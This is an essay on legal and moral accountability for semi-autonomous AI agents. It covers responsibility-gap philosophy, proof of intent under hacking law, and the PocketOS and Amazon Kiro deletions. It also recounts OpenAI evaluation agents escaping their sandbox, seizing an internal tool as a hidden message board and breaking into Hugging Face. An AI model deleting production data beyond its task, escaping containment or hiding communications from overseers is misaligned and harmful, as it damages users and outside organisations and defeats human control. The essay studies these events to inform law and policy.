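# Accountability for Semi-Autonomous AI Systems: Proving Intent, Authorisation and Foresight After Release

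## Who controls an AI system after release, and what must be proved

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. Many agents are semi-autonomous, meaning that a person sets the task and the system works through it, sometimes for hours, without that person approving each step. Businesses already use agents to write software, handle customer requests and trade. When an agent causes harm, nobody can sue or punish the software, because AI has no legal personality. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, traces many of the legal difficulties to this lack of legal personality.

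A person or an organisation has to answer for harm caused by an AI system, and someone has to connect the system's act to them. This step, called attribution, usually depends on whether the person meant the harm, permitted the act or should have expected it. If the connection can't be made, there is an accountability gap, meaning a harm for which no one has to answer.

### Developer, deployer and user

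The developer trains the model or builds the product on it. The deployer configures the system, gives it access to files, accounts or money, and puts it into use. The user gives it a particular task. "Creator" means the developer or the deployer where the difference does not matter. A system is released when it leaves its developer's testing and starts to act for others or on outside systems.

One company can hold all three roles, or several companies can share a role. According to the Law Commission, a small set of organisations develops the largest models, and other firms train those models further or build them into products. The law firm Enyo Law describes a typical supply chain as data providers, model developers, application developers and users. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to resolve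 a customer's complaint and wants a draft reply. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send without confirmation. If the agent sends out private information, the cause is the combination of the request, the access and the setting, rather than any single instruction.

The developer, the company using the system and the individual user can sometimes all control the same setting. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, used to ask the user to approve each action unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that from 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans instead let an automated check allow or block each action. A company's administrator can fix the mode for all staff; otherwise, users can change it with a keystroke.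 Anyone investigating a harmful command would need to know whether Anthropic, the administrator or the user chose the setting that allowed it.

Anthropic made the change because users were approving 97% of the requests. It also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine ones. Of these testers, 13.6% stopped the command, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial setting, but so few testers stopped the command that a recorded click on "approve" seems to be weak evidence that anybody considered the act.

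The developer, deployer and user of an AI system differ in how much they can see of what it did. Anthropic can follow a piece of work from start to finish in Claude Code, but it sees much less when other companies reach its models through an API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has "no reliable way" to join separate API requests into a single session. It could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed the agent's work. The deployer is better placed to know those things because they happen on its own systems, but it did not train the model and cannot examine how the developer did. A user may see only a task and a result.

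Developers, deployers and users have different means of controlling a running system. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can change the model's behaviour, add filters, close a customer's account or withdraw the model. The deployer can revoke a password or narrow the agent's access. A user who is watching the system can interrupt it.

A developer loses almost all control over a model when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on private machines. The developer cannot see what people ask of those copies, correct them or take them back.

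In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was investigating an intrusion and needed a model to analyse the attacker's commands. The hosted models it tried first refused, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), none of the attacker's data left the company's environment. This use was legitimate, but an attacker could also download the model and run it just as privately.

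### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. A coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live store of its customers' records, on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* listing. The founder, Jer Crane, posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, on X the next day. He wrote that the agent had been doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

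The agent needed a token for that, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete production data. The agent did so with one command in nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation. The volume's backups were stored in the volume itself and were deleted with it, which left Crane with a copy three months old. On the Saturday morning, car rental firms had no record of who the customers at their counters were.

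When asked for an explanation, the agent produced text listing the rules it had broken. One of them forbade destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so it is debatable whether the rule even covered the deletion.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully empowered token had called an old part of the interface that lacked the usual delay before deletion (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's fuller answer in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that the request carried a valid token and Railway's system carried it out as it would any other. Railway has since put a 48-hour delay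 on such deletions.

Cooper and Crane said that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact, but The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reported that a three-month gap remained. The Deep Dive also reported that neither Anthropic, which trained the model, nor Cursor, which built the coding tool, had made a public statement.

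| Decision | Who made it | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model, Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Crane left the model's share of the blame for a later post |
| Building the coding tool and its standing instructions | Cursor | Crane says Cursor advertised protections that failed |
| Choosing that model and tool, and adding project rules | PocketOS | Little; Crane says he bought the best on sale |
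| Creating the token and keeping it in a file | PocketOS | Crane says nothing warned him how far its power reached |
| Designing the tokens, and deletion without confirmation | Railway | Crane says narrower tokens did not exist; Abdelwahab says they did, but that the sign-up steps did not make the choice obvious |
| Setting the task | PocketOS | Nothing; no one claims that it included a deletion |
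| Deleting the volume | No person | Whose act it should count as |

Railway did not develop, deploy or use the agent, but its design choices strongly affected the size of the loss. PocketOS was both deployer and victim. The rental firms had no part in any of these decisions, and any firm seeking compensation would have to prove facts about an agent it had probably never heard of.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

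OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion that Hugging Face was investigating in July 2026. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had been measuring its models' skill at cyberattack in an internal evaluation, with some of the usual safeguards deliberately switched off. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems in pursuit of a better test result. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, neither company knew which model was responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, and found evidence three days later that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI called their behaviour unintended. Its technical report, published in August alongside an outside investigation by the evaluator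 METR and Redwood Research, left out the instructions it had given the agents.

All of this happened in testing, before release. One of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, while the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, is now a public product. The test ran with safeguards missing and an unusually large allowance of computing effort, so the incident doesn't show how often released agents break into systems. Such an act would also be hard to trace after release, and probably harder. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, and held every record, yet it still needed about a week to learn what its agents had done. After release, several companies hold the records, and some have reasons to keep them private.

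### Was the act meant, permitted or to be expected?

Who has to prove what depends on the kind of case. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes to punish and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the injured party sues, usually for money, and need only show that its version is more likely than not. English lawyers call this the balance of probabilities, and American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence. Suppose a court thinks it 60% likely that a company told its agent to copy a rival's files. The rival can win on that point in a civil claim, but a prosecutor with the same evidence should lose. If the evidence is evenly balanced, both lose. Missing records therefore tend to hurt whoever has to prove the point, which is normally the side that brought the case, though some statutes shift the burden to the defendant.

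In law, a person intends a result if they aim at it or know that it will follow from their act. Prosecutors must prove intent for most serious crimes, including offences under the hacking statutes, and claimants must prove it when they allege fraud. Nobody has suggested that anyone at PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic or Railway wanted the database deleted.

Authorisation is permission for an act from someone entitled to give it. The parties may disagree about whether it was given, depending on what each has at stake. If a supplier has filled an order from a company's purchasing agent, the supplier needs to prove that the company gave the agent power to buy. The company, to avoid paying, will try to show that the order exceeded the agent's limits. The supplier formally bears the burden of proof, but once it produces an order sent with valid credentials, the company must offer some evidence of its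 own or risk losing.

In a hacking case, the prosecutor has to prove that the defendant lacked permission, usually from the computer's owner. PocketOS shows how the same evidence can be used to argue that permission was present or absent. In Brinsa's reading, the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it held. Abdelwahab relies on the agent's access, while Crane relies on the written rules.

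A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the creator's position would have expected that kind of harm. This matters most in negligence, the civil wrong of causing damage through lack of reasonable care, where the claimant ordinarily has to prove foreseeability. Crane could argue that the deletion was foreseeable. He lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agent destroyed data despite instructions, and says that Railway's customers had been asking for years for access tokens with narrower permissions. He also quotes Cooper's first reaction, that the deletion should not have been possible and that "We have evals for this", meaning tests. Such tests would show that Railway had considered the risk. Railway could answer that a customer who leaves a password where an agent can read it should also expect harm.

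### Gaps in the facts and gaps in the rules

A claim can fail because of a gap in the facts, where the law would hold someone liable if anyone could establish what happened, but nobody can. It can also fail because of a gap in the rules, where everyone agrees on what happened but no law makes anyone liable for it. Better records can close a gap in the facts, but only a legislature or a court can close a gap in the rules.

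The Law Commission warns of cases under the rules in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does (quoted in PPC Land). Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no settled answer after models from OpenAI and Anthropic breached outside organisations during testing.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of English lawyers chaired by one of the country's most senior judges, is more confident. It published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. The statement's central theme, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), is that victims have remedies in contract, negligence and other established law without any statute on AI. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, a developer or deployer could be liable for what an AI system does autonomously unless the harm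 was unforeseeable. The taskforce expects the gaps to be largely factual, and the Law Gazette reports its concern that claimants may struggle to prove causation when an autonomous system made the decision.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The taskforce dealt only with what LawtechUK, which hosts the statement, calls "non-deliberate AI harms under English private law". The Law Commission was also looking at criminal and public law. Criminal law requires a guilty mind, so it is the area where a harm that no person intended is most likely to fall outside every rule.

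The facts of the PocketOS case are unusually complete, down to the text of the command, and the remaining dispute is mostly about contracts and reasonable care. On 16 July, by contrast, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack but had not identified a defendant. Within five days, OpenAI followed a monitoring alert to its own agents and came forward. If the intruder had been running downloaded weights on private machines, no developer would have had an alert to follow.

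## The argument that nobody is morally responsible

The PocketOS records show exactly which command deleted the database, but no person chose to delete it. Some philosophers argue that in such cases it would be unfair to blame anyone, however good the evidence. They mean moral blame, the resentment or condemnation a person deserves for doing wrong, rather than a court order to pay. If they are right, better records cannot close every accountability gap, because sometimes nobody is morally to blame.

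### No control, no responsibility

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument an influential form:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. When a machine learns while it operates, its manufacturer, programmer and operator can neither predict nor control some of what it does.
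3. Nobody is therefore responsible for those acts.

Matthias supports the first premise with the way people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because a user cannot expect a candle to explode. Sometimes neither the user nor the manufacturer has control. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost.

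He then supposes that the vehicle learns, storing pictures of the ground it has crossed with an estimate of how hard each crossing was, and using them to steer. When it falls into a hole, the operator can reply that they gave no such command, and the programmer that the algorithm was sound and the vehicle was acting on pictures it collected on Mars. Matthias's other examples include a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but not what the lift will do for any one passenger. Because the lift learns by trial and error, its designer has to allow some mistakes.

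Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

Today's agents only partly fit the second premise. A model like the one PocketOS used does not change its weights while it works, so it does not learn in quite Matthias's sense. But it acts on files, error messages and passwords that its developer never saw, so particular acts are still hard to predict.

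The weaker point is in a footnote, where Matthias admits that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but much of the later debate is about whether it is the main one.

### Programmer, commander and machine

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to autonomous weapons. In his example, an aircraft directed by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine has not made a targeting error and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he considers who could be charged for the bombing.

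If the programmers warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the buyers accepted the risk. Sparrow thinks that if the weapon also learns from experience, blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He argues that the officer who sent the weapon out, though a more natural candidate, can't fairly answer for a target that the machine really chose. Nobody can hold the machine responsible unless they can punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that people could take seriously.

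Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to bear full responsibility. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because either no one answers for the deaths or an officer takes the blame unfairly.

Sparrow concedes, however, that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where some shells will land off target and the officer who gave the order remains responsible. The officer escapes blame only if the machine's choices are its own in some sense stronger than mere unpredictability.

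Today's agents probably do not make choices in that sense. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant reserve the word for a being that governs itself by moral principles. They argue that no current AI system governs itself in this way. Sparrow needs less than Kant's kind of autonomy, since his child soldiers lack it too. But he gives no test for when a system stops resembling artillery and starts resembling a child, and he admits that the boundary is fuzzy. The comparison is also awkward for him because most people would blame the adults who armed the children, even for killings that those adults did not order.

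John Danaher (2016) describes a "retribution gap", in which people want someone to punish for a harm but no suitable person exists. Following Danaher, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) warn in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people may look for a scapegoat. According to Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Danaher also thinks that mere negligence does not deserve retribution. On this view, a retribution gap can exist even where somebody was plainly careless and ought to pay compensation.

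An outage at Amazon in December 2025 shows how the person closest to a failure can get blamed for it. Medsker and Virmani recount that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was supposed to fix a defect in a cost-reporting service. Instead, it deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this user error because the engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer had no way to interrupt the deletion. Amazon had a two-person approval rule for human engineers but had never extended it to agents. Whoever was in charge of that rule seems at least as good a candidate for blame as the engineer.

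### Choosing to release an unpredictable system

The obvious reply to Matthias is that somebody decided to deploy the machine. Himmelreich (2019) develops this reply in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, while accepting that responsibility requires control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur without that order.

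Suppose a commander tells a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander controls whether an armed machine that might bomb somebody is patrolling the region. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and controlling it amounts to controlling a risk. The commander does not control whether the weapon bombs one particular column of soldiers, since in a similar situation it might have bombed a different target or none.

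Himmelreich gives two analogies. In the first, a killer operates a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but is obviously responsible. Unlike most commanders, the killer has bad intentions, so Himmelreich adds a case with good ones. The leader of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader may not deserve blame, but must answer for the decision to take the risk.

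The probabilistic outcome is somewhat uninformative. The weapon will bomb some target or no target whatever happens, so the outcome is informative only because Himmelreich includes the fact that the commander deployed the weapon. The commander therefore controls only the decision to deploy. Himmelreich more or less accepts that, strictly speaking, the commander is responsible for the risk and not for the particular bombing. His reply also doesn't address knowledge, the other half of Matthias's first premise.

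To address knowledge, Königs imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle and sends it out, unable to control it or predict precisely what it will do. She makes no effort to find or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Her ignorance does not excuse her, because she should have done more to foresee the danger. Königs infers that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody's carelessness or malice caused the harm. He then challenges those who believe in gaps to describe conduct that would be blameless when an autonomous system causes the damage but blameworthy when an ordinary machine does. He accepts that someone might be able to do so. He lists Himmelreich and Daniel Tigard among the writers who deny that gaps arise at all.

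Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault, as Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller observed in 2016, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. This is a good challenge, but it assumes that people know what reasonable care requires. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that lawyers are still arguing about what counts as reasonable for AI. If engineers set the standard themselves, they may sincerely find that nobody was at fault when a well-informed outsider would disagree.

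Königs also thinks that responsibility gaps, if they exist, are not much of a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this makes no sense, because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that it should trouble people. This disagreement is mostly about words. Königs defines a gap as harm for which, because of the system's autonomy, nobody deserves blame, and this leaves open whether it matters. He grants that if the definition included the claim that someone ought to be responsible, he would say that no gaps exist. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

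### Taking responsibility without fault

Someone might also take responsibility voluntarily. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener grants for the sake of argument that some AI systems create responsibility gaps, and asks whether certain people could take responsibility simply by performing a speech act.

Promises work in roughly this way, since making one creates a duty that did not exist before. A chief executive who tells customers that the company will answer for whatever its AI agent does may well give them a claim to an explanation and compensation. It is harder to see how the announcement could make her guilty, because if she took every reasonable precaution before the harm, that is still true after she has spoken. Relying on people to accept responsibility voluntarily is also risky, because they have most reason to stay silent when the damage is greatest.

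### Four gaps rather than one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be absent while the others are present. Much of the debate treats responsibility only as blame.

| Gap | What goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | A self-driving car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
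| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor cannot explain a diagnosis reached with an AI system |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | Private contractors cannot or will not explain errors in a US state's welfare system |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm in advance | A manager sincerely believes that limiting her product's harms is not her job |

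Matthias was writing about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think he also attributed too much to machine learning, since large organisations produced culpability gaps long before AI. When many people each contribute a little to a bad result, it may be unfair to blame any one of them, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. A self-driving car adds more contributors, including the car maker, its software suppliers, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that regulate the road.

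Their remedy is "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons that Santoni de Sio had developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. It sets two conditions for the whole arrangement of people, organisations and technology:

- **Tracking:** the arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** for each relevant act of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use knows enough about what it can and cannot do. The same person also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for it, and is capable of meeting that responsibility.

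Himmelreich considers this account demanding, especially for the machine, because he takes it to require a weapon that responds to moral reasons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that the people in the arrangement can be the ones who respond to those reasons.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply tracking to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who could have intervened. But Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and Arizona had allowed the tests to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Uber and Arizona both deserve some blame, at least at first sight, and owe the victim's family an explanation.

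### Tracking and tracing in the PocketOS case

Tracking clearly failed at PocketOS. Crane wanted his customers' records left alone. In text it generated afterwards, the agent described guessing that the deletion would affect only staging data, without checking whether production used the same volume. Such text is weak evidence of why an agent acted, but the deletion fitted neither Crane's reasons nor the facts.

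Railway's systems did not track those reasons either. According to Abdelwahab, a person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion made by a program through the API could not be undone. A customer has the same reason to want the chance to undo a deletion in both cases. Commercial plans also played a part, as they did with Uber. Crane notes that Railway had promoted a new connection for AI agents the day before the deletion.

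Tracing is harder to judge. PocketOS knew that agents make mistakes, since it had written safety rules for this one, but Crane says he did not know what the token could do. Railway knew what its tokens could do and that its API had no undo. It also knew that some of its users were agents, and Abdelwahab describes the link between what people ask for and what gets done as "looser" with agents than with human users. But Railway presumably did not know that PocketOS had left such a token where an agent could find it. Cursor and Anthropic knew more about the agent but less about PocketOS's storage. Nobody seems to have known all of this.

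On a strict reading, tracing failed too, which leaves a culpability gap of the many-hands kind. But PocketOS could have checked what the token allowed before saving it, and Railway could have given its API the same delay as its dashboard from the start. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road can deserve blame for that decision, although they find blaming the engineers who developed it more controversial. By the same reasoning, some blame for PocketOS's loss probably belongs to people at both companies, even though none of them chose the deletion.

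### Where blame runs out

Nobody seems to be to blame in a fairly narrow class of cases, where everyone who built, released, configured and used the system took reasonable care and it still did harm. If PocketOS had given its agent a token limited to staging, Railway had delayed every deletion, and the agent had got around both precautions by a method no tester had seen, it would be hard to say who had done wrong. This excuse weakens after the first such act, because a company that has heard of it should be looking out for the next. There may also be nobody to blame when a harm results from many omissions, each too slight to condemn anyone for.

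In such cases somebody still decided to take the risk, and that alone means they owe an explanation. The head of the mountain rescue team owes one to the families even if the order was right. A deployer likewise owes its customers an explanation of why it gave an agent so much access, whether or not the decision was careless.

Königs distinguishes blame from what he calls moral liability for damages, a moral duty to compensate people for damage one has caused. It may be fairer for the loss to fall on a company that chose the risk and hoped to profit from it than on a car rental firm that had no say. Crane saw himself as a victim, but he spent the day after the deletion helping the rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The law can impose a similar duty through strict liability, and Matthias mentions taxation and insurance as ways of spreading the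 cost more widely.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on compensation alone. A company that can easily afford to pay may have little reason to change, and it pays nothing for careless conduct that happens to hurt nobody.

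## Intent: proving what a person meant

Criminal law can be a stronger deterrent where compensation is too weak, because courts can imprison directors and punish failed attempts. But prosecutors usually have to prove intent, which is harder when the defendant acted through an AI agent.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on for their criminal law, ranks four mental states from most to least blameworthy. The table applies them to a person whose AI agent enters another company's computers without permission.

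| Mental state | What the person had in mind | Typical proof |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wanted the agent to enter | An instruction to break in, or a payment for the stolen data |
| Knowledge | She was practically certain that it would enter, whether or not she wanted it to | Reports she had read of earlier runs in which it nearly always did |
| Recklessness | She knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead | A warning she ignored, or a safeguard she switched off |
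| Negligence | She was unaware of a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | What other people in her position knew and did |

Most lawyers use "intent" to cover both purpose and knowledge. Proving negligence doesn't require evidence of what a person was thinking, because the court compares their conduct with a reasonable person's.

Nobody can observe a mental state, so courts infer it from what people did and said. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man openly collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them as scrap. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge told the jury to presume criminal intent from the taking itself. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the jury should have decided from all the circumstances whether he meant to steal. *The Phantom Agent*, by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, relies on this case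 in arguing that courts have always constructed legal intent from evidence.

With a human burglar or hacker, the act is often the best evidence of intent. A person who spends six hours trying passwords is not doing it by accident. If an AI agent does the same, that shows how the agent pursues a task, but it is much weaker evidence of what the person who started the agent meant to happen.

### One break-in, three instructions

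Suppose a sales manager wants a rival's price list, and her agent enters the rival's computers and copies it. The break-in is the same in the three cases that follow, but her part in it differs:

1. She told the agent to break in.
2. She told it to get the list by Friday, whatever it took, and gave it software for testing computer security. She knew that the list was not public.
3. She asked for a summary of public prices. The agent found a login page, guessed the password and went in. She had never considered that it might.

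The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or CFAA. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in this offence, and a Senate report explained that the access had to be the person's "conscious objective". The offence therefore requires the highest of the four mental states.

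The first case is ordinary hacking carried out through an AI system. Federal law treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if she had committed it herself, so it doesn't matter that software issued the commands. Her instruction to the system would prove the charge if someone kept a copy.

In the second case the manager was probably reckless, because she took an obvious risk. Recklessness is not enough for the CFAA, which applies it only to damage that follows an intentional, unauthorised access. Someone who recklessly causes the access itself does not commit an offence. The prosecutor's best hope is to persuade a jury that she wanted a break-in and avoided saying so, which would make the second case like the first. The security software and any evidence that she knew of no lawful way to get the list would help. Her later use of the list would help less, because being pleased with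 a break-in afterwards doesn't make it intentional, though that use might break other laws, such as those on trade secrets.

The third case fails completely because the manager did not know of any access, let alone want it. She may have been negligent, but negligently letting software enter a computer is not an offence under the CFAA. The statute also allows civil claims, so the rival could sue her, but it would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

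Justice Department policy creates a further obstacle, according to Johnson (2026) in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, because prosecutors need evidence that the defendant knew, when she acted, why her access was unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for the recent incidents under the current statute.

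### Does existing law already cover this?

On 30 September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm testified to a Senate subcommittee about the Hugging Face intrusion. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout any of the long reports on the intrusion, the report "would read like a criminal indictment" with a confession included.

Ohm's substitution of "employee" for "agent" works because courts treat what a company's employees knew and intended as the company's own knowledge and intention. The Supreme Court approved this rule for criminal cases in 1909. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face for OpenAI's benefit, a court could have convicted OpenAI based on the employee's intent. An AI agent has no intent that the law recognises and can attribute to the company, so intent is the one element a prosecutor lacks when an agent does the same thing.

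Ohm told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit hacking law, because legislators wrote that standard for human perpetrators, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He was more hopeful about civil law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he listed negligence, product liability, and the federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. He still wanted new legislation because he expected the courts to produce "a lot of confusing case law" without it.

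Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is more pessimistic. He told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, yet "no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. By contrast, Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, think existing liability laws work better than new rules would. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Republicans also complain that the federal government is not enforcing existing laws, as Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

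The sales manager's three cases suggest how far each side is right. In the second case, the rival has a plausible negligence claim against her, whatever happens to the criminal charge. In the third, suppose she had limited the agent's access sensibly and neither she nor its developer had reason to expect a break-in. A human who did what the agent did would be a criminal, but the rival might have no fault-based claim against anyone. Weil's warning fits that case well. Bessent's principle would make somebody pay, but negligence law makes creators liable only for harm they carelessly cause.

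Some lawyers think repeated incidents will solve the problem of proving intent. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim ignorance, and that it would be hard to call a further break-in anything less than "knowing". Several incidents have already occurred. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reported that its models had entered the production systems of three organisations during security evaluations (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026).

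Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge on Kajunju's argument. A company that has read about these incidents knows that agents sometimes break into computers, but it may not be practically certain that its own agent will do so on the next run. If one run in ten thousand ends in a break-in, the company knows of a risk, and a jury would have to decide whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. A company that runs a hundred thousand agents is in a worse position, because at that rate it can be nearly certain that at least one will break in somewhere.

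Ryan Calo, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He said the defendant would have to be "at least reckless", but then described someone "substantially certain" that the crime would occur, which is closer to knowledge than to recklessness. According to the Tech Policy Lab, he added that proving someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", which helps claimants in negligence most.

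Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wants to lower the legal standard of fault. According to Roll Call, he announced a bill that would hold AI firms responsible for designing agents recklessly, and users for deploying them recklessly. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. This is the first of the manager's cases and the one that existing law already handles best.

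### *LASST v. OpenAI*

The day before Ohm testified, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face intrusion. It sued under California law, which avoids some of the CFAA's difficulties. Section 502 of the state's Penal Code applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. LASST therefore has to prove knowledge rather than purpose, and it need not show that OpenAI's staff accessed Hugging Face's systems themselves.

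LASST offers two ways of finding that knowledge. It alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The first allegation faces the same difficulty as Ohm's substitution. LASST cites reasoning in which some of the agents described their conduct as out of scope and unethical. Even if such text reliably showed why an agent acted, a court would still have to accept that software can know something in the legal sense and that its knowledge counts as OpenAI's.

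The second allegation depends on dates. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out LASST's chronology, much of which comes from the technical reports by OpenAI and METR:

- By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in an internal software tool to reach the internet.
- On 26 June, they took administrator control of the tool, which they were also using as a hidden message board.
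- On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised tool offline.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the evaluations, and the agents soon built a new message board.
- On 10 and 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.

If LASST can prove this sequence, the two days between shutdown and restart matter most. OpenAI would have known that something had gone wrong, yet it restarted with the agents' usual cyber safeguards still off. That looks like strong evidence of recklessness. To prove knowledge, LASST would need to show that somebody at OpenAI understood before 10 July that the agents were likely to enter outside computers. Staff messages from those two days would help, because they should show what the people who took the tool offline thought had happened to it.

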